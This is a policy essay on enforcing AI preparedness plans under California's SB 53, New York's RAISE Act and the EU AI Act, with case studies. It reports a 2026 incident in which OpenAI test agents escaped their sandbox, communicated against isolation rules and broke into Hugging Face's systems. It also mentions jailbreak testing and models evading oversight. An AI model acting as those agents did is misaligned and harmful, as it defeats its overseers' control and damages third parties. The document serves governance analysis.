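# Enforcing Preventive Duties and Preparedness Plans in AI Governance

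## Preventive duties and preparedness plans

A preventive duty is a legal duty to take steps against a harm before it happens. An organisation can breach it even if no harm follows, as a chemical plant does when it lacks a required emergency plan. Such duties often require a preparedness plan, which sets out in writing how an organisation will identify, reduce and respond to severe risks. Regulators already demand these plans from nuclear plants, offshore oil operators, banks and chemical plants. Since 2025, lawmakers have begun to demand them from the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York also passed a law in 2025 and Illinois followed in 2026, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The European Union's AI Act places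 extra requirements on the largest general-purpose models.

These laws rest on the idea of forward-looking accountability, which means answering for what one does, or fails to do, about risks that have not yet caused harm. Philosophers distinguish this from responsibility for the past. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how people should supervise AI systems that act on their own, treats prospective responsibility as an obligation to see to it that something is the case, whereas retrospective responsibility concerns who must answer once something has happened. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows a rule from criminology for deciding who should have a forward-looking duty. The law can reasonably assign it to whoever controls the offender, the target or the setting, whatever that person intends. Under this rule, an AI system has no preventive duty because it controls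 none of the conditions that produced its conduct, so the developer is responsible for training it to stop safely.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, when an injured party sues and a court decides what a careful person would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a case decided by comparing the cost of a working radio receiver with the value of the cargo lost for lack of one. The comparison was possible because the cargo had a price and had already been lost. Liability also prevents some future harm, since other shipowners read the judgment and buy radios. But it depends on a loss that somebody can prove and somebody can pay for, and the worst harms that AI laws address might meet neither condition. A preventive duty lets an inspector object to the missing radio before the ship sails.

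Preventive duties apply before harm has occurred, so enforcement cannot depend on showing damage. The law therefore has to state in advance what it requires, from whom and by when. A general call for responsible behaviour is not enough. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) makes this criticism of proposals for "permissionless innovation", under which developers can deploy their systems without approval, subject only to loosely defined accountability. The paper argues that accountability needs "clear governing structures that are enforced".

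### From an aim to an enforceable duty

No court could enforce "manage catastrophic risk" as it stands. An enforceable duty must specify who holds it, what triggers it, what act it requires, what counts as adequate, what evidence shows compliance, who enforces it and what remedy applies to a breach. SB 53 is a good example because its drafters specified most of these elements but left one almost undefined.

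The phrase "preventive duties" does not specify who bears them. A cloud provider could say the company that trained the model is responsible, and that company could say the same of the customer who deployed it. SB 53 puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large one also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The EU's threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models is ten times lower, at 10^25, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can work out whether it is above the threshold.

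Even when a law names the company responsible for a duty, the company can delay by claiming it was about to start, unless the law specifies when it must act. SB 53 therefore ties its requirements to dates and events. Large developers must review their plans at least once a year and publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, which the Act defines through a list of serious events, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

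A duty to "manage" a risk is hard to enforce, because managing could mean hiring a hundred engineers or putting the subject on a board agenda, and a company accused of doing too little would always have done something. California's SB 53 instead requires a document, the frontier AI framework, which it defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It also defines a catastrophic risk, in the text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The duty therefore does not cover ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot.

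According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of topics, including industry standards, the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and the mitigations that follow. The law does not specify how low the thresholds should be or how strong the mitigations should be. California's legislators chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the successor bill, calls it "very light-touch". Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank's study of the new law, describes requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The argument for this restraint is that nobody yet knows the best practices well enough to write them into a statute. But it also means a developer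 with a thin plan can comply in full.

Enforcement also requires a regulator to be able to detect violations. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, but the companies write those summaries themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against the law as a national model, and the Act does protect whistleblowers, but enforcement still depends on insiders when only they can see a violation.

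A preventive duty also needs both an enforcer and a remedy. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in autumn 2026 has neither. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary commitment to "robust internal controls", and nobody can sue under it if a signatory's controls prove weak. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

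Together, these parts turn "manage catastrophic risk" into roughly the following rule. A company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, review it yearly, and report defined incidents on time. If it fails to do so, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A court could apply this rule, but could not use it to strike down a plan for being bad.

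### Having a plan, following it, and having a good one

Scholars call this type of rule management-based regulation. The law requires firms to write and follow their own risk plans but does not prescribe a technology or a result. Such a law can impose three separate duties, and people who argue about AI legislation often use "compliance" to mean different ones.

A duty to have a plan is the easiest to check, because an official can quickly see whether the developer has published a framework on its website. SB 53 adds a test of completeness, since its penalty section covers failure to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework that omitted a required topic would presumably be a breach.

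Section 22757.12 requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, and the penalty section makes failure to do so a violation in itself. Enforcing this duty requires inside knowledge, because the framework is public but most of the developer's conduct is not. It also requires a framework precise enough for a breach to be identified. Nolan (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance". Fortune (2026) later added a note to the story explaining that OpenAI had meant a statement in the model's safety report to clarify what the company called ambiguous language in its framework. Whoever is right, the episode shows that the duty is weakened because the company that wrote the framework also offers the authoritative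 reading of it, and vague drafting makes a breach harder to prove.

Requiring that the plan be adequate holds the company to an external standard. If a developer promises to hold one meeting about risk before each release, and always does, it has followed its plan. Only an adequacy standard, some legal test such as "reasonable care" or "credible", would allow anyone to object. The abandoned EU directive on AI liability, as quoted in *Catastrophic Liability*, gives a bare version of such a test, defining a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct" set by law to avoid damage to protected interests such as life and property. Somebody then has to decide, before an accident happens, what conduct meets the standard for a technology that changes every few months.

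The duty to follow a preparedness plan is also in tension with the duty to make the plan adequate. If the law penalizes companies for breaking commitments but sets no minimum standard for those commitments, a cautious company lawyer will advise promising less.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to prevent it. The evidence consists of the two companies' published accounts, a short outside investigation, and allegations that no court has yet tested.

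OpenAI gave its fullest account in a technical report released on 26 August. Its staff were measuring how well two models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' true ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company already sold in a more restricted form. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, accounted for most of what followed. From 8 July, agents (copies of the models working on assigned tasks without step-by-step human direction) got past the controls that kept them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

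Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and contained it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from end to end. The company's analysts had examined more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible, and the company had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside its network, and on 20 July its staff connected this activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. In a public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, which came three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure.

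Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their remit excluded the earlier warning signs, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. Their findings are independent evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI remains the main source on its own conduct.

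According to that source, an internal team had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet against the rules in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

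California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", given a testing environment that the state calls flawed. OpenAI replies, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta also cites 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the figure comes from the complaint, in which the state alleges that OpenAI disclosed losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The article warns against reading these company-reported cases as 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

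Judged against the three duties, the incident poses a problem for a law like SB 53. OpenAI had a plan, its Preparedness Framework, but it is hard to judge from outside whether the company followed it. The plan's quality is the more important issue. OpenAI admits that behaviour like this does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and says it is now drawing up rules for when staff must escalate a warning and who may halt a test. If those rules did not exist on 27 June, the on-call staff may have broken no promise by letting the evaluation run, and only a duty to have an adequate plan would cover that gap.

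It also matters when a duty begins. A duty that began at release would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California officials concluded the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

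### Five views of who should write, judge and police the plans

People who agree that developers should prepare for severe harm still disagree about who should be in charge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach behind SB 53, in which developers design and publish their own safety practices and are held accountable for following them, while government checks their claims. Others want a public authority to set the standard and reject plans that fall short. Supporters of licensed independent verifiers would leave much of the judging to outside specialists, and Illinois has moved in this direction by requiring third-party safety audits. Others see less need for new rules or institutions, because attorneys general and injured parties can already sue under general law. Some would rely on voluntary commitments because they think mandates do more harm than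 good. The main disputes are over when a plan is adequate, whether compulsory plans change what companies do or only what they write, who besides developers should have duties, whether outsiders can tell if a company is following its plan, and whether a sanction can work before any harm occurs.

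## Holding developers to their own published plans

California's approach starts from the premise that the companies building frontier models know far more about them than the state does. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three research leaders from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment how the state should proceed. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) the following June. The report endorsed no particular bill, but it recommended the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 later adopted.

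OpenAI's testing suggests why a legislature might hesitate to write the rules itself. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the coding model, describes how the company measures whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack. One test checks whether the model can break into emulated computer networks. OpenAI changed its cyber tests with five releases between April 2025 and February 2026. In the last round, the model twice found a route the test designers had overlooked, extracting secrets from a logging service. A regulation that fixed the test in early 2025 would have been out of date within months, and hardly anyone outside the company could have explained why.

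In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the legislature's problem as an "evidence dilemma". Rules written too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They want the law to produce the missing evidence. Each published framework records what a company considered dangerous and how it planned to respond. After a few years, legislators can compare those records with what went wrong and write firmer rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had already called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

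SB 53 does less for the "verify" half of the slogan. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish and to create robust ways to check safety claims independently. SB 53 provides for incident reports and whistleblower protection, but on outside evaluation it only requires a company to describe its approach. The Carnegie authors accept that California has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Some people who worked on the guide have since joined the bodies it discusses. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives the companies' reports.

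### What California requires of a framework

The Act's central sentence, in the copy at AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

1. drawing on national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
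3. applying mitigations once an assessment calls for them;
4. reviewing those assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
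9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

The tenth subject extends the plan to unreleased models, although the Act requires transparency reports only when a developer deploys a model. The computing threshold includes computing used in later work on a model, such as fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under it by splitting one large training run into an initial run and later improvements. Frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue do not need a framework, but they must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model.

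The Act defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than its thresholds for casualties and damage suggest. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A framework could therefore comply without addressing any other danger.

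Two bans on false statements back up the duty to follow the plan. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are carrying out their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The bans apply to statements made anywhere, including in press releases, interviews, and the framework itself.

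A developer may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the Act does not define a good justification. Read literally, the rule would let a company drop a safeguard, release a model without it the next day and explain the change weeks later. A court might reject that reading, because the developer must both publish its framework and comply with it, and an unpublished amendment is arguably not yet part of the framework.

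California's legislators wrote in their opening findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But the sections that a court can enforce contain no duty of care.

### How New York differs

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill in 2025. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, it would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That was an adequacy standard, although the developer applied it first. The final text dropped that standard and, as Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP, cut back developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

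What remains resembles California's law closely enough that the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the framework provisions as using the same language, but a few words differ in ways that could matter in court. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York's attorney general can therefore object that a framework is not detailed enough, an argument that California's wording makes much harder.

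New York also has an office that can make the objection before a lawsuit. The Act creates it within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and lets it write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and a contact person, which they must renew every two years. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule for sending its summaries of internal risk with another reasonable one by notifying the state, while in New York the office must agree to the change.

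These powers are modest. The disclosure statement covers names and addresses, not model safety, and the office has no express authority to reject a framework. But a regulator that can issue rules can define what "in detail" means.

### A vague promise and a measurable one

Suppose one developer writes in its framework, "we test in secure environments", and a rival writes, "Machines used for cyberattack tests have no connection to the public internet, and staff stop a test within one hour of any alert that this has failed." Both companies then have the same kind of escape from a test environment.

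In either case, California's attorney general would first have to prove that the company was a large frontier developer, that the sentence was part of its framework at the time, and that it covered the model and test in question. After that, the two cases differ.

| | "We test in secure environments" | No internet connection; stop within one hour |
|---|---|---|
| What the promise meant | How secure "secure" is, probably through expert witnesses on industry practice | Little to prove beyond the ordinary meaning of the words |
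| What the company did | That the whole set-up fell below that level before the escape | That a connection existed, or that more than an hour passed between alert and stop |
| Main evidence | Design documents, competing experts, comparison with other laboratories | Network logs and time-stamped alerts |
| Likely defence | The environment was secure by the standards of the time, and one control failed | The alert concerned something else, or the hour began later |

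The escape alone would not prove that the vague promise was broken, because escapes can happen despite good security, but it would nearly prove that the measurable one was. If OpenAI had made a promise like the measurable one before the Hugging Face incident, much of a case could have depended on what the 27 June alert concerned and when staff stopped the run.

A company can comply with precise clauses and still be unsafe. Agents might leave by a route that nobody classed as an internet connection, and a one-hour limit that suits this year's models could be far too long for next year's. A sensible framework would probably combine a few precise duties, which are easy to enforce, with a general duty that covers what they miss.

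Real frameworks also mix precise and vague promises, but the most important ones are often vague. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes one numerical threshold, under which a model counts as critical for self-improvement if, among other possibilities, it delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. The central commitment has no number: OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm.

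The GPT-5.3-Codex release shows how hard it would be to break that commitment. Testers hired to defeat the monitoring system spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI published these results and still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, partly because users who got through would still face detection and enforcement. That judgment may well have been reasonable, but to challenge it, an attorney general would have to show that the remaining risk exceeded a limit the framework never states. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the document, makes the same complaint, that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment".

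Even the framework's firmest instruction leaves OpenAI discretion. If a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A court could apply the word "halt", but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and the halt ends once OpenAI has specified those safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold.

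### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The February 2026 complaint about this model, from the watchdog group The Midas Project, was the first public attempt to hold a developer to its framework under SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI had rated the model as High risk for cybersecurity but failed to put in place the safeguards its framework required at that level. These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

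The dispute is over how to read a table in the framework, which has a row for each danger, with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. In the row for High cyber capability, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Midas relied on the safeguards column. OpenAI answered that the condition in the risk column applied to both columns, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

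Both readings are possible. The heading over the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", supports OpenAI's reading because it ties the safeguards to the risk described and calls them guidelines. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also supports OpenAI, because it lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response to that ability in a model with High capability. But the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its "ambiguous" wording could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

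On OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that the model lacked it, and the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one outside benchmark. But US government testers saw it keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI mentioned "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its own analysis of the tests. The company also conceded that it had no robust way to measure this ability and had relied on substitute measures.

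OpenAI was unsure whether the model had High cyber capability and assumed, as a precaution, that it did. It also could not rule out long-range autonomy, yet it assumed that the model lacked it. SB 53 does not forbid treating the two uncertainties differently. Uncertainty about autonomy would also favour the company in court, because the attorney general would have to prove that the model had an ability that nobody can yet measure well.

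One element of the case would be fairly easy to prove, because OpenAI itself wrote that its monitoring of models in internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. If Midas's reading is right, OpenAI's own statements provide most of the evidence against it. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

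The episode offers evidence both for and against "trust but verify." As supporters hope, a small watchdog could compare a company's promises with its practice within days of a release, using only published documents. OpenAI had been publishing both kinds of document before the law required it, but SB 53 made a discrepancy between them a possible violation. However, the company's right to explain what it had meant was an obstacle to the complaint. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which only have to follow a plan of their own choosing and describe it honestly.

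### Developers rewriting their plans

The ambiguity that made OpenAI's position defensible dates from an April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. The earlier version tracked "model autonomy" as a separate danger. The new one split it up and moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics because, OpenAI said, the threat models for it were not yet mature enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that autonomy was emerging too fast for that.

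The same revision loosened the rules on release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". OpenAI would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing one at critical risk if a rival had already released something similar. The revision also removed political persuasion from the framework, and OpenAI now handles it through usage rules and its guidelines for model behaviour.

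Anthropic gave up a better-known promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. Three more versions followed by the end of May, according to Anthropic's list.

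The rewrite was partly a retreat, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now also has chapters on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. Readers may learn more about Anthropic's risks under the new policy than under the old one. However, the old policy said what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell short, and reporting a risk does not by itself prevent harm.

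The law cannot explain all of these changes. OpenAI loosened its framework five months before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic blamed competition and the absence of regulation, so commercial pressure is enough to explain them. The changes show how unreliable a voluntary commitment is once a rival moves ahead. SB 53 would have required a published justification for a material change to a statutory framework, and Anthropic voluntarily published one the day it made its change.

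Anthropic's policy may not have been a statutory framework at all. Before SB 53 took effect, the company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

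Companies can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI's original framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 53's threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion, so the framework never exactly matched the law. But having two documents also lets a company separate its ambitious promises from its enforceable ones. An attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy counts as a framework whatever its title, because the Act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. No court has ruled on this.

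### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Suppose two companies each keep training a model after their safeguards have fallen behind. One had promised to pause, and the other had promised to "take appropriate steps". Only the first has clearly broken the law, although both did the same thing and the first at least set out to do better. Any company that sees this will make vague promises. Over time, frameworks would become less specific and provide worse evidence, which the approach exists to collect.

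Defenders of the approach can answer that the ten subjects limit how empty a framework can be. A document that skipped third-party assessment, or mentioned thresholds without describing how the company sets them, would not be the "compliant document" that the Act requires. This helps prevent omissions but, at least in California, does much less to stop a company from writing agreeable generalities on each subject.

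The ban on misleading statements is a better answer to vague frameworks. A company with a vague framework will still want to tell customers, journalists and legislators that its models are safe, and those claims are usually more specific. If its framework says only that it tests "in secure environments" but it tells a newspaper that its test machines cannot reach the internet, it has made a checkable statement about how it manages risk. If that statement is false, it could be a violation. The ban also covers OpenAI's assurance that it was complying with SB 53. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an ambiguous framework makes it easier for a company to be honestly mistaken.

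Courts could also discourage vagueness by reading unclear language in a framework against the developer. Judges often treat contracts this way, holding an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and a developer is the sole author of its framework. If a California court did the same, ambiguity would become a risk for the company. But the court might equally decline, since SB 53 imposes penalties and judges tend to read penalty provisions narrowly. The Midas complaint would have been a good test of which approach a court would take.

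Finally, supporters can argue that if frameworks grow vaguer each year, legislators will have evidence of it and can respond with stricter duties. That depends on legislators wanting to, and New York adopted a less strict rule after its legislature had already passed a stricter one.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail a framework needs among the choices California still faces. The state has given no agency clear power to make that choice. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the Act covers, but lawmakers replaced even this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The attorney general can sue over a framework after the fact but cannot send one back for being too vague.

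## A public authority that sets the standard

Under SB 53, a developer decides how dangerous a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards, and how strong those safeguards should be. Supporters of public standards think no company should make these decisions alone, however capable its staff, because the company profits from releasing a model while other people bear most of the risk.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is bad for society. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, and it still expects to profit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even a careful company that knows the odds exactly could release such a model.

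A developer's engineers may be the best judges of how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but whether the public should have to live with that risk is a political question. A legislature can at least claim to decide on behalf of the people exposed, who can vote it out. A common standard would also protect cautious companies from less cautious rivals. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it blamed competition and a lack of effective regulation. A rule that bound every competitor would address both problems.

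The EU's AI Act puts part of this argument into law. In March 2025, while experts were still drafting detailed guidance on the Act, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) reminded Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that legislators had already settled which risks developers must assess. These include risks to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. On this view, a developer cannot drop any of them because it finds the subject immature or inconvenient.

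### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, apply to models with "systemic risk". These are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and whose effects could spread widely across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level as having systemic risk.

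A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not belong among the most advanced, but the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model reached the threshold, so disputing the model's status does not delay them.

Article 55 of the Act imposes four duties on these developers:

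1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development;
3. track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

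SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to risk and then follow that description, while Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to mitigate the risk. A developer that fully followed its own plan could therefore still breach the EU law if the plan was too weak to reduce the risk.

But the four duties are too general to guide an engineer's daily work, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a more specific code of practice. It published the code in July 2025.

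### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Code's Safety and Security chapter (in English at the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) contains ten commitments. A developer might be training a model whose hacking ability is improving quickly.

The developer first needs a framework, the Code's version of a preparedness plan. It must set out when the developer will test the model during training, what level of risk it accepts and why, which safeguards each level calls for, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The developer must settle the framework at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, an unredacted copy within five business days.

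Every signatory must next identify risks, starting with four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must then look for others, using a longer list that includes threats to infrastructure and the concentration of power. The Code introduced the requirement to examine manipulation three months after OpenAI dropped political persuasion from its own framework.

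For each danger, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could happen. It then tests the model with evaluations that are at least state of the art and estimates the probability and severity of the harm, as a number or a rating such as "moderate". In the hacking example, the developer might describe a criminal group using the model against a hospital network, measure how far the model gets in a copy of such a network, and judge how many groups would try this.

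The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why its use of those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and attackers can get around safeguards. If a model might be one good training run away from the next tier, a developer that took the margin seriously would treat it as already in that tier.

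Under the next measure, a developer will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This comes close to the pause that Anthropic once promised voluntarily, although the developer still judges the risks itself.

The Code sets a specific standard for some safeguards. Companies must protect unreleased models from theft by at least an outside group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, existing attack infrastructure and a budget of up to €1 million. Other safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which includes withstanding attempts to defeat them.

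By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a model report justifying the release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would fail, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of what the model did as well as its score. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first.

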